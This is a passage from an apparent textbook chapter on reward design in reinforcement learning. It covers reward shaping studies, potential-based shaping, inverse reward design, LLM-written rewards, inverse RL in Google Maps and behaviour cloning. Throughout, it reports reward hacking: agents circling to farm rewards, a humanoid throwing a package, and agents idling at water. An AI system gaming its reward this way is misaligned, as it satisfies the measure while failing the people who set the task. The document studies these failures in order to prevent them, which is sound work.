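Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 and $c$ and $d$ to 1 gives the true score, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Instead of using those values, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent along the way, which researchers call reward shaping.

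The experts had training but not long experience. Most were doctoral students at US research universities, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward and checked its true score, to judge the rewards separately from the learning. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of participants had written a reward whose best policy did not do the task. The positions changed with every new agent, so a good reward had to work in both layouts.

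The researchers also looked for rewards that suited one algorithm or setting and failed with others. They selected the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. They then retrained agents on all of their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one on at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over a full training run and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. This is a loose test of overfitting because it ignores how the rewards did with each participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may simply have picked the worse reward.

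A separate experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 settings of the four numbers and ranked the settings by true score, then repeated this with the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward that trains a good agent in one setup may therefore work only because of that setup. This is a problem because people usually design rewards by trial and error. In a survey of 24 other practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

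### Grading steps when the algorithm adds them up

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each state looked. Participant 25 gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These values are sensible grades for the states, but the best policy for the resulting reward is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out.

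RL maximises the sum of the rewards. Under participant 25's reward function, an agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on nearly every step, while one that leaves for the food may become thirsty on the way and then lose a point per step until it gets back. The longest route in the larger of the two grids takes 16 steps, and an agent that has just drunk has less than a one in five chance of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. The trip is still the better choice under the true score, which gives no reward for waiting at the water.

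Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Participant 23 did, and warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. But the reward function this participant submitted gave that state 0.5, and in the opposite-corner layout the best policy under it kept the agent at the water.

In a smaller case, suppose a thirsty agent is at the water with 20 steps left, the food is 8 steps away, and thirst won't return after a drink. The best plan is to drink once, walk to the food and eat 11 times. To make sure the agent learns to drink, a designer adds a point for every drink.

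| Plan | True score | With a point per drink | With a point for ending thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink once, walk, eat 11 times | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Drink 20 times | 0 | 20 | 1 |

With a point per drink, the agent scores highest by never leaving the water. Halving the bonus would fix this layout, since going for food would then earn 11.5 points and staying at the water 10. But if the food were 15 steps away, the agent would have time for only four meals, and staying at the water would again score higher, 10 to 4.5. A designer who had tested only the first layout would have no reason to suspect a problem.

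### Bonuses that cancel out

In the last column of the table, the reward depends on a change of state. The agent gains a point when its thirst ends and would lose a point if thirst returned. Drinking again when it is not thirsty doesn't change its state, so the agent can't collect the bonus over and over.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that says how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

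$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy starts from the same state, so their totals all shift by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

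The lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a real case that this rule would have prevented. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on one side and receiving no penalty on the other. With a potential based on distance to the goal, the penalty for riding away would have equalled the reward for riding back.

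The ideal potential is the total reward an optimal agent could still collect from each state. Nobody knows that number in advance, but a rough estimate can speed up learning considerably. For a grid, the estimate can be as simple as the distance left to walk. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why a bad estimate does no lasting harm. A learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its first guesses of how good each state is, and experience then corrects those guesses.

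The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study could not have used this method, because their four numbers scored states rather than changes between states. The method also preserves the underlying reward even when that reward is wrong. If the delivery robot's reward leaves out the flowers, potential-based bonuses will help it learn more quickly to trample them.

### Reading the reward as evidence

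A designer usually writes a reward function with a particular environment in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should take that environment into account and treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

Suppose the designer tested the minutes-only reward in gardens without flower beds. The robot would have behaved the same way there whatever the flowers were worth, so the missing penalty isn't evidence about their value. If a test garden did have a bed and the robot crossed it, the missing penalty is some evidence that the designer didn't mind.

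The method describes each path by a list of features $\phi$, such as minutes walked and beds crossed, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w$. The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for an environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features the robot produces there when it follows $\tilde w$. The robot's belief about the true weights is then

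$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the belief before seeing the written reward. The numerator is large if the behaviour that the written reward produces would be good under $w$. $\beta$ measures how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same quantity over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate $w$ gains weight only if the designer's choice suits it better than the alternatives would have. In gardens without beds, the value of the flowers affects neither the numerator nor $\tilde Z(w)$, so the belief about it doesn't change.

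The robot also needs a cautious way to act on this belief. If it acts on the mean, as the robot in the garden did, it still crosses the bed to avoid an 8-minute detour, even though the damage could be worth up to 12 minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible weights from the belief and chose the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^{*} = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w}\; w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

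If the sample includes values near 12, the robot takes the detour. Comparing worst cases requires a reference point, because a reward has no natural zero. Moving the zero can change which path looks safest without changing what the designer wants. In preliminary tests, measuring rewards against the average features from the designer's environment worked best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the likely weights.

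The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the written reward sent the robot to a target while preferring dirt. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer had not thought of. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava because the reward did not penalize it. A robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as target.

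No people wrote rewards for this experiment, so it can't show how well the method handles human mistakes. The Hungry Thirsty results partly support the method's central assumption, since 11 of the 30 rewards worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. But five failed even in the easy layout, and most of the errors were of the same kind, grading states, whereas the formula assumes random errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors as a problem for later work.

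The method also takes a lot of computation. Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a separate planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation samples a limited number of these rewards. The other plans once with the written reward, treats the resulting behaviour as if it were $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and runs IRL on them. Planning was still the bottleneck with these approximations. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one.

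Caution also has a drawback, because the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction. The method trains a policy on the current reward, asks a person to compare its runs with those of an ordinary reference policy, and adjusts the correction to fit the person's choices. It tries to leave the written reward alone where it already ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the method prefers to lower the score of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that score something bad too highly.

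This matched or beat every alternative tested on the flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built, including the one that left cars waiting on a motorway ramp. It needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated person whose choices followed the true reward, so real people would probably need more.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward code from a description of the task, and they make some of the same mistakes as people. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the model's rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, much like the cyclist of 1998. It reached the goal about 5% of the time.

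Wang and colleagues then added a repair loop. The system trains an agent briefly, checks for warning signs such as high reward with little success, and asks the model to revise the code, up to three times. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded at the end of training.

| Task | Success reward only | Model writes once | Model writes and repairs | People write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
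| Key, door and goal (DoorKey-8×8) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Rooms along a corridor (KeyCorridor) | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Gap in a strip of lava (LavaGap) | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Four connected rooms (FourRooms) | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The first two rows show that people shape rewards because an agent that almost never reaches the goal by chance has nothing to learn from. In the last two rows, the agent could already learn something from success alone, and every added reward lowered the average, including the ones people wrote.

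The repair loop deserves less credit than the table suggests. The model had a list of common mistakes during the repair loop, but not when it wrote a reward only once. When Wang and colleagues gave the same list to both versions, using three models on two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically reliable. Generating several rewards and keeping the best was also competitive with the repair loop. Most of the gain may therefore come from the list and the extra attempts, both of which are easy to provide.

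A success rate also can't show how the agent succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid told to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using only numbers from training, produced a humanoid that threw the package. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 watch videos of each trained agent, check them against every part of the instruction and rewrite the reward. At one stage the humanoid was leaning on the package with its torso, so GPT-5 changed the code to reward forward motion only while both hands were touching the package.

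On four whole-body tasks, this system scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions, against 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's human-written rewards. It completed 42% of the tasks, slightly fewer than Eureka, while the completion rate with the human-written rewards was 8%. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, did the scoring, so it may overlook some of the same problems as the model that wrote the rewards.

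In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it, another case of the subgoal problem. Training is also a difficulty because each candidate reward needs its own run, and the search on the whole-body tasks used eight candidates in each of five rounds. Newer models will probably write better first drafts, but someone still has to say what counts as following the instruction.

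### When to write the reward anyway

A written reward is still the right choice when its total is itself something people want. Knox gives two common examples in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If an agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal, its total measures the time taken. If it gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its average total is the chance of winning. The true score in Hungry Thirsty also passes this test, since it counts steps without hunger, but Participant 25's total doesn't correspond to anything anyone would want to maximise.

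Knox recommends writing this plain reward first and keeping any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot the plain and shaped totals during training. If the shaped total rises while the plain one falls, the agent is collecting bonuses but doing worse at the task.

Designers can also test a reward before training anything, by asking people to rank a few possible runs and checking whether the reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) scores this agreement from −1 to 1. When 11 practitioners were choosing between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, their success rate at picking one that trained a good agent rose by 41% with the score. The study was small, and choosing a reward is easier than writing one. But the check takes little work, and including one run that stays at the water would have revealed the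 flaw in participant 25's reward.

None of these checks will find something that nobody thought to include. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising a fixed, incomplete reward leads to arbitrarily large losses. The danger arises when what was left out competes for resources with what the reward counts, as the flowers compete with a shorter path. Go is safe in this respect because nothing outside the board is at stake. A designer who can't rule out such omissions has reason to prefer a system that stays cautious in unfamiliar places, or one that learns from people what the reward leaves out.

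## Google Maps learns what drivers prefer

Few drivers could say how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a steep hill or a hard left turn, so nobody can simply write these trade-offs into a reward. But drivers make them on every trip, and Google Maps records a huge number of trips. Google also knows the environment. Each road segment is a state, each turn is an action, and a turn always leads to the same next segment.

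These are good conditions for inverse reinforcement learning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) used it to learn a reward for roads all over the world. When Rawat and Rust surveyed the field in August 2026, this was still the largest published real-world application they knew of.

### From recorded trips to a reward

IRL has to cope with drivers who disagree. Of two people making the same journey, one may take the main road and the other a back street, and no single reward makes both routes uniquely best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed only that drivers choose better routes more often. Their method describes each route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and gives it the probability

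$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)}{Z(w)}.$$

The method learns the weights $w$, and $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$ is the route's total reward. Dividing by $Z(w)$, the sum of the numerator over all possible routes, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

Many other sets of route probabilities would reproduce drivers' average use of motorways and left turns. This formula gives the set with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so the model adds no preferences that the averages don't require.

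Suppose 60 of 100 drivers take a flat route and 40 take a hilly one that is otherwise the same. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the gap between the rewards:

$$e^{R_{\text{flat}} - R_{\text{hilly}}} = \frac{60}{40} = 1.5, \qquad R_{\text{flat}} - R_{\text{hilly}} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

With more routes and features, the method finds the weights by repeated correction. Each weight moves in proportion to the difference between drivers' average use of a feature and the model's prediction:

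$$\Delta w \propto \bar\phi_{\text{drivers}} - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w)\,\phi(\xi).$$

If the hill starts with a weight of 0, the model predicts that 50% of drivers will cross it. Only 40% do, so the difference is −0.1 and the weight falls. At a weight of −0.1 the model predicts 47.5%, which is still too high. The weight keeps falling until the prediction reaches 40%, at −0.41. In general, training raises the reward of features that drivers use more than the model predicts and lowers the reward of those they use less.

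If the flat route also takes two minutes longer, this split is no longer enough to work out how much drivers dislike the hill. If $m$ is how much they dislike an extra minute and $h$ is how much they dislike the hill, we know only that $h - 2m \approx 0.41$. The hill could be as bad as 3 extra minutes, or as bad as 4. A second pair of routes can provide the missing value. If two flat routes elsewhere differ only by two minutes, and 69% of drivers take the quicker one, then $2m = \ln(69/31) \approx 0.80$ and the hill is about as bad as 3 extra minutes. A large city has many such pairs of routes.

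It also has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from each segment. These sums give the probability of every turn. A second pass, forwards from the starting point, gives the expected use of every segment.

They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. The predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's route on 53.0% of test trips. The figure was 43.1% for a model that predicted the fastest route, and 46.6% and 50.8% for two other IRL methods.

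### Ten segments at a time

Barnes and colleagues had 200 million road segments and 110 million training trips, compared with about 300,000 road segments in Pittsburgh. Maximum entropy IRL has to repeat its two passes for every destination each time it updates the weights.

The method can also break down because routes can loop. Suppose every segment leads to two others and has a reward of −0.5. Adding a segment doubles the number of routes and multiplies each one's exponentiated reward by about 0.61, so the total across routes grows by 21%. The longest routes then dominate, and the modelled driver never arrives. With a reward of −1 per segment, the total shrinks by 26% each time and the calculation works. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition, and saw training become unstable when rewards were too close to zero.

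Their own algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, does the compute-intensive calculation only for the next $H$ segments. A standard search first finds the best route to the destination from every segment. The algorithm then calculates turn probabilities as in maximum entropy IRL, but starts from those results and works back only $H$ steps. In effect, the modelled driver considers every way of covering the next $H$ segments and follows the best route after that.

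Setting $H$ to zero gives an older method that assumes drivers always take the best route, and setting it to infinity gives maximum entropy IRL. A horizon of $H = 10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this horizon also describes people better, since drivers may compare nearby streets carefully and think only roughly about the rest of the trip.

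Simplifying the map, mainly by merging segments where a driver has no choice, also made training 2.7 times as fast. Using separate reward models for different regions saved time too, because they could train in parallel. The final model had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

### One reward for every destination

A driving policy depends on the destination, because the best turn at a junction may differ for the airport and the station. A complete table of turns therefore needs an entry for every combination of segment, turn and destination. On this map, it would have 200 million times as many entries as a table of rewards.

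A neural network trained to copy drivers could take the destination as an input instead. But Google would have to run the network at every junction of every requested route, and small errors would build up along the way.

The reward for a segment stays the same wherever the trip ends. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes how Google can therefore compute all the rewards in advance, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route between any two points. IRL suits this task partly because ordinary route finders could already do the planning once the rewards were known.

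### Where the improvement came from

The worldwide model's suggested route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6% of test trips, compared with 42.8% for a system that used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, the improvement was 24.1%, but they had no worldwide data for these vehicles and measured it in nine test cities.

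Exact matching is a strict test because the average drive covers about 100 segments and one different turn counts as a failure. Where drivers split 60 to 40 between two routes, no single suggestion can match more than 60% of them. The measured overlap between suggested and actual routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

The trips also came from people using navigation, so many had probably just seen a route that Google suggested. This may have inflated the old system's match rate, because anyone who followed its suggestion counted as a match. The new system may also have learned some of the old one's tendencies from these trips.

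Results from the nine cities show how much each part of the method contributed. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| How the system chose routes | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| New IRL algorithm, simple weighted features | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| New IRL algorithm, neural network | 46.3 | 50.0 |
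| New IRL algorithm, one adjustable number per road segment | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| New IRL algorithm, network plus segment numbers | 50.3 | 55.6 |
| Next-best IRL algorithm, network plus segment numbers | 50.1 | 55.5 |

For driving, learning simple weights from trips added 2.8 percentage points over the hand-tuned penalties, the richer reward added another 4.8, and the new algorithm added only about 0.2. Barnes and colleagues report the algorithm's relative gain as 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, and call both statistically significant. However, the p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, so neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold, although the team argues that its test was conservative. The stronger argument for the algorithm is that it trains faster.

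The hand-tuned penalties produced slightly worse two-wheeler routes than travel time alone, which suggests that even specialists find these trade-offs hard to write down. But with simple features, the older IRL method, which assumes drivers always take the best route, did slightly worse than the penalties, matching 42.4% of drives. Every learned reward also started from the hand-tuned one, so IRL improved a written reward here rather than replacing it.

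None of these figures directly measures whether the new routes are better for drivers, who may take a poor route out of habit. Barnes says live experiments with Google Maps users also produced improvements, but gives no figures.

### The gate in Nottingham

Most of the richer reward's advantage came from giving each road segment its own adjustment. These adjustments often correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a large gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. From those trips, the model learned a large positive adjustment for the gated segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads.

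In Spokane, Washington, the map had the opposite error. It showed a road segment as drivable although flexible posts blocked it. Training gave that segment a large negative adjustment, which reflected the blockage rather than drivers' preferences.

Both corrections improve the routes, but neither represents a preference. IRL treated its map as correct, so it could fit the drivers' behaviour only by changing the reward. If the city removed the posts in Spokane, the reward would keep steering drivers away until someone corrected it or trained it on new trips.

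### Many rewards, the same routes

Even with a perfect map, more than one reward fits the trips. If drivers respond twice as strongly to rewards as the model assumes, the 60 to 40 split implies a reward gap of 0.20, not 0.41.

The potentials from reward shaping cause a less obvious ambiguity. Suppose one reward counts only minutes, and a second also subtracts a point for every 10 metres climbed and adds one for every 10 metres descended. Every route from a house at an elevation of 50 metres to an office at 90 then scores 4 points lower under the second reward than under the first, however many hills it crosses. Each route therefore has the same probability under both rewards, so no number of trips could show which one drivers have.

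Route planning doesn't require this information. But if someone used these rewards to choose between two equally distant supermarkets, the second reward would favour the one lower down.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under common models of human behaviour. If drivers behave as maximum entropy IRL assumes and the environment stays the same, every reward that fits their complete behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order, so any of these rewards can be used for planning in that environment. If a method instead assumes that people always act optimally, their behaviour reveals the best policy but usually not how the others compare.

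Those guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Suppose a road is blocked on one day in ten. A reward of −10 on blocked days and a reward of −1 every day both average −1, so they predict the same choices. If repairs reduce the blockages to one day in a hundred, the first reward averages −0.1 but the second still averages −1.

A small change in how much the future counts can do as much damage. A potential $\Phi$ cancels out only if the planner uses the same discount factor as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's factor is $\gamma_1$ and the planner's is $\gamma_2$, the bonuses add up to

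$$(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_2^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and some state has a potential of 1,000, each visit to that state earns an extra 10 points before discounting. The demonstrations don't limit $\Phi$, so this extra reward can outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor, or in how likely actions are to lead to particular states, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can be as wrong as their measure allows.

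These are worst cases over every mathematically possible reward. A reward limited to 22 sensible road features can't include an arbitrary potential. Restricting the candidate rewards is therefore a reasonable defence, but it works only if they still include one close to the true reward.

### When the human model is wrong

The inferred reward also depends on the model of human behavior. Suppose three routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 begin with the same turn, route 3 begins with a different one, and drivers use all three equally often. Maximum entropy IRL assigns all three the same reward.

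A common alternative, the Boltzmann model, assumes that drivers judge each turn by the best route that follows it. In the same trips, two-thirds of the drivers take the first turn, so under this model routes 1 and 2 are better than route 3 by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 points. Each minute subtracts 0.4 points, as in the earlier example, so this difference equals 1.7 minutes.

The choice between these two models hardly mattered in Google's nine cities. With the richest reward, the Boltzmann model matched 49.9% of drives and maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1%.

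Skalse and Abate show which errors in the Boltzmann model IRL can tolerate. As long as people take the best action more often than any other in every situation, IRL with this model still finds a reward with the right best policies. For that reward to rank all the other policies correctly too, the model can be wrong only about how noisy people's choices are. Methods that assume people choose perfectly lack this tolerance.

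People's errors are often systematic. They may give too much weight to the next few minutes, for example, or avoid risks more than the average outcome justifies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that very small errors in the model of human behavior can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. If 50.5% of drivers take the flat route but the data show 49.5%, an error of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference.

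Part of this result comes from the error measure, which compares how rewards rank policies and ignores how much is at stake. A 50.5 to 49.5 split corresponds to a gap of 0.02 points, or about three seconds of driving, so a route planner that gets this preference backwards does almost no harm. The same mistake would matter more if someone applied the hill's weight to a mountain pass with 200 times the climb, where the gap would be ten minutes.

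They also prove that IRL can fail badly when the probabilities it uses for each action's outcomes are slightly wrong. Spokane's blocked road is a practical example of this kind of error.

### Goals or mistakes

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both people's preferences and the human model. The 60 drivers out of 100 who chose the flat route may dislike hills and usually choose well, or like hills and usually choose badly, or not care and follow a habit that happens to favour flat roads. All three explanations predict the same trips, so data on more trips wouldn't show which is right.

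People usually prefer the first explanation because it seems simpler, but a habit with no goal can also be very simple to describe. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner that looks for the simplest combination of reward and human model will always have some useless solutions available.

The argument is correct, but it applies only when behaviour is the only information available, and engineers nearly always know something else. Even the modest assumption that drivers choose the better turn more often than the worse one excludes drivers who love hills and keep avoiding them. The designer has to supply this assumption, though, and can't use the trips to check whether it is true. It is least reliable where most drivers make the same mistake, as when a misleading sign sends them down a slow road.

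### Evidence from more tasks and imperfect people

Watching someone do different tasks can reveal things about their reward that watching them repeat one task can't. Amin, Jiang and Singh prove in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system can identify a person's reward quickly if it can choose the tasks it watches them do.

In the garden, the longest detour the owner would take to avoid the flowers was between 0 and 12 minutes. Suppose the robot could first watch the owner at a bed with a 6-minute detour. If the owner goes around, the next bed should have a 9-minute detour, and otherwise a 3-minute one. Each choice halves the range, so after seven choices it is less than 6 seconds wide.

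Google can't set up detours to test its users, but traffic, roadworks and millions of destinations provide some of the same variety. Amin and colleagues also studied a system that has no control over its tasks. It can't always identify the reward, but it can limit its serious mistakes if a person corrects each one. With $d$ features and a tolerated loss of $\varepsilon$, the number of these mistakes grows no faster than $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$, even if an opponent picks the tasks. Both results require the person to demonstrate the best behaviour every time.

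*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Its method requires a limit on how much reward each demonstrator might be losing, and it keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits.

Suppose a gardener takes a 5-minute detour around the owner's flowers, and a courier crosses a flower bed rather than take a 7-minute detour. If each choice is at most one minute worse for the owner than the best one, the flowers must be worth between 4 and 8 minutes. Neither person has to be an expert, and more demonstrators can only narrow the range. Kim and colleagues prove that a varied enough set of imperfect demonstrators can be enough to infer the reward, even if none comes close to the best behaviour. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy IRL remains wrong because it tends to treat whatever people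 do often as good.

The weak point is that someone has to supply the limits. If the designer trusts the gardener and the courier completely, the range narrows to between 5 and 7 minutes, which would exclude a true value of 4.5.

When no more evidence is available, a system has to act on one of the rewards that remain. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) compare three ways to choose. Picking any reward that fits is optimistic and often fails in new environments. Planning for the worst-case reward can make a system too cautious. They recommend planning with an average of the remaining rewards, as the robot in the garden did.

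That average still depends on which rewards the designer includes and how much weight each gets. Even treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely favours some behaviours before the system has seen any demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli correct for this, which makes the guess fairer but adds no information about what the person wants.

### Familiar roads and new ones

Google's route planner avoids most of these difficulties because it learns the reward and uses it on the same roads. It only has to find the best route, and if it ranks two nearly equal routes in the wrong order, the driver loses a few seconds. New trips can correct the reward when roads change. The planner can recommend routes without identifying why drivers avoid a street, or predicting whether a newcomer who is still finding out which roads they like would choose differently next year.

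To work in new places, a reward has to capture why drivers prefer some routes. Barnes and colleagues found that their regional models were less accurate outside the regions where they were trained, probably in part because preferences differ locally. The segment numbers, which contributed most to the improvement, can't transfer. A road without trips has no number of its own, so only the general part of the reward applies to it. In the nine cities, a neural network without segment numbers still beat hand-written penalties.

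## Self-driving cars that combine demonstrations with a written reward

People who use Google's route planner still do the driving, but a self-driving car has to choose a steering angle and an acceleration several times a second, among people who react to what it does. Its designers have only partial knowledge of the environment, the reward and good behaviour. They can simulate the car's own motion well, but other people's reactions badly. They can easily assign a penalty to a crash, but nobody has a formula for good driving. They have plenty of recordings of human driving, but these contain few emergencies.

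### How copying drifts off course

A cloned policy that matches human drivers almost perfectly on recorded trips can still drive badly. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, a mistake takes the car somewhere no recorded driver ever was, and every later decision is wrong too. A 10-second drive (100 decisions) then contains 0.5 wrong decisions on average, and a 100-second drive about 48. A drive ten times as long has almost a hundred times as many wrong decisions because the policy is more likely to make a first mistake and, on average, has more decisions left to get wrong after it.

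Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general form of this result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states an expert visits, and each step has a cost of at most 1, the policy's total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs for several rounds. In each round, an expert gives the right action for each state the policy reaches, and the policy is retrained on all the data collected so far. The number of extra wrong steps is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in states the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most wrong steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could always recover within 5 steps, the same error rate would lead to about 0.5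 wrong steps in the 100-second drive instead of 48.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track floating in space. Training the cloned policy on more expert laps did not make the car fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the car stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

On a real road, this method would require letting a half-trained policy drive. It also helps least where mistakes are irreversible. If one wrong action can cause a crash, $u$ can be as large as the remaining length of the drive, and the method's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

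### When copying is enough

Cloning doesn't always do this badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the gap between the cloned policy's performance and the expert's can grow at most in proportion to the length of the task. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the policy is flexible enough to represent the expert, and that it uses the same parameters at every time step. It also assumes training with the logarithmic loss, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The calculation above held the error rate fixed, but demonstrations of longer tasks also contain more steps to learn from. Under these conditions, correction by an expert can't improve the general guarantee.

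Steering is a harder case because its actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a simple cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. If the system can be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the policy commit to short sequences of actions, and collecting demonstrations that explore more widely.

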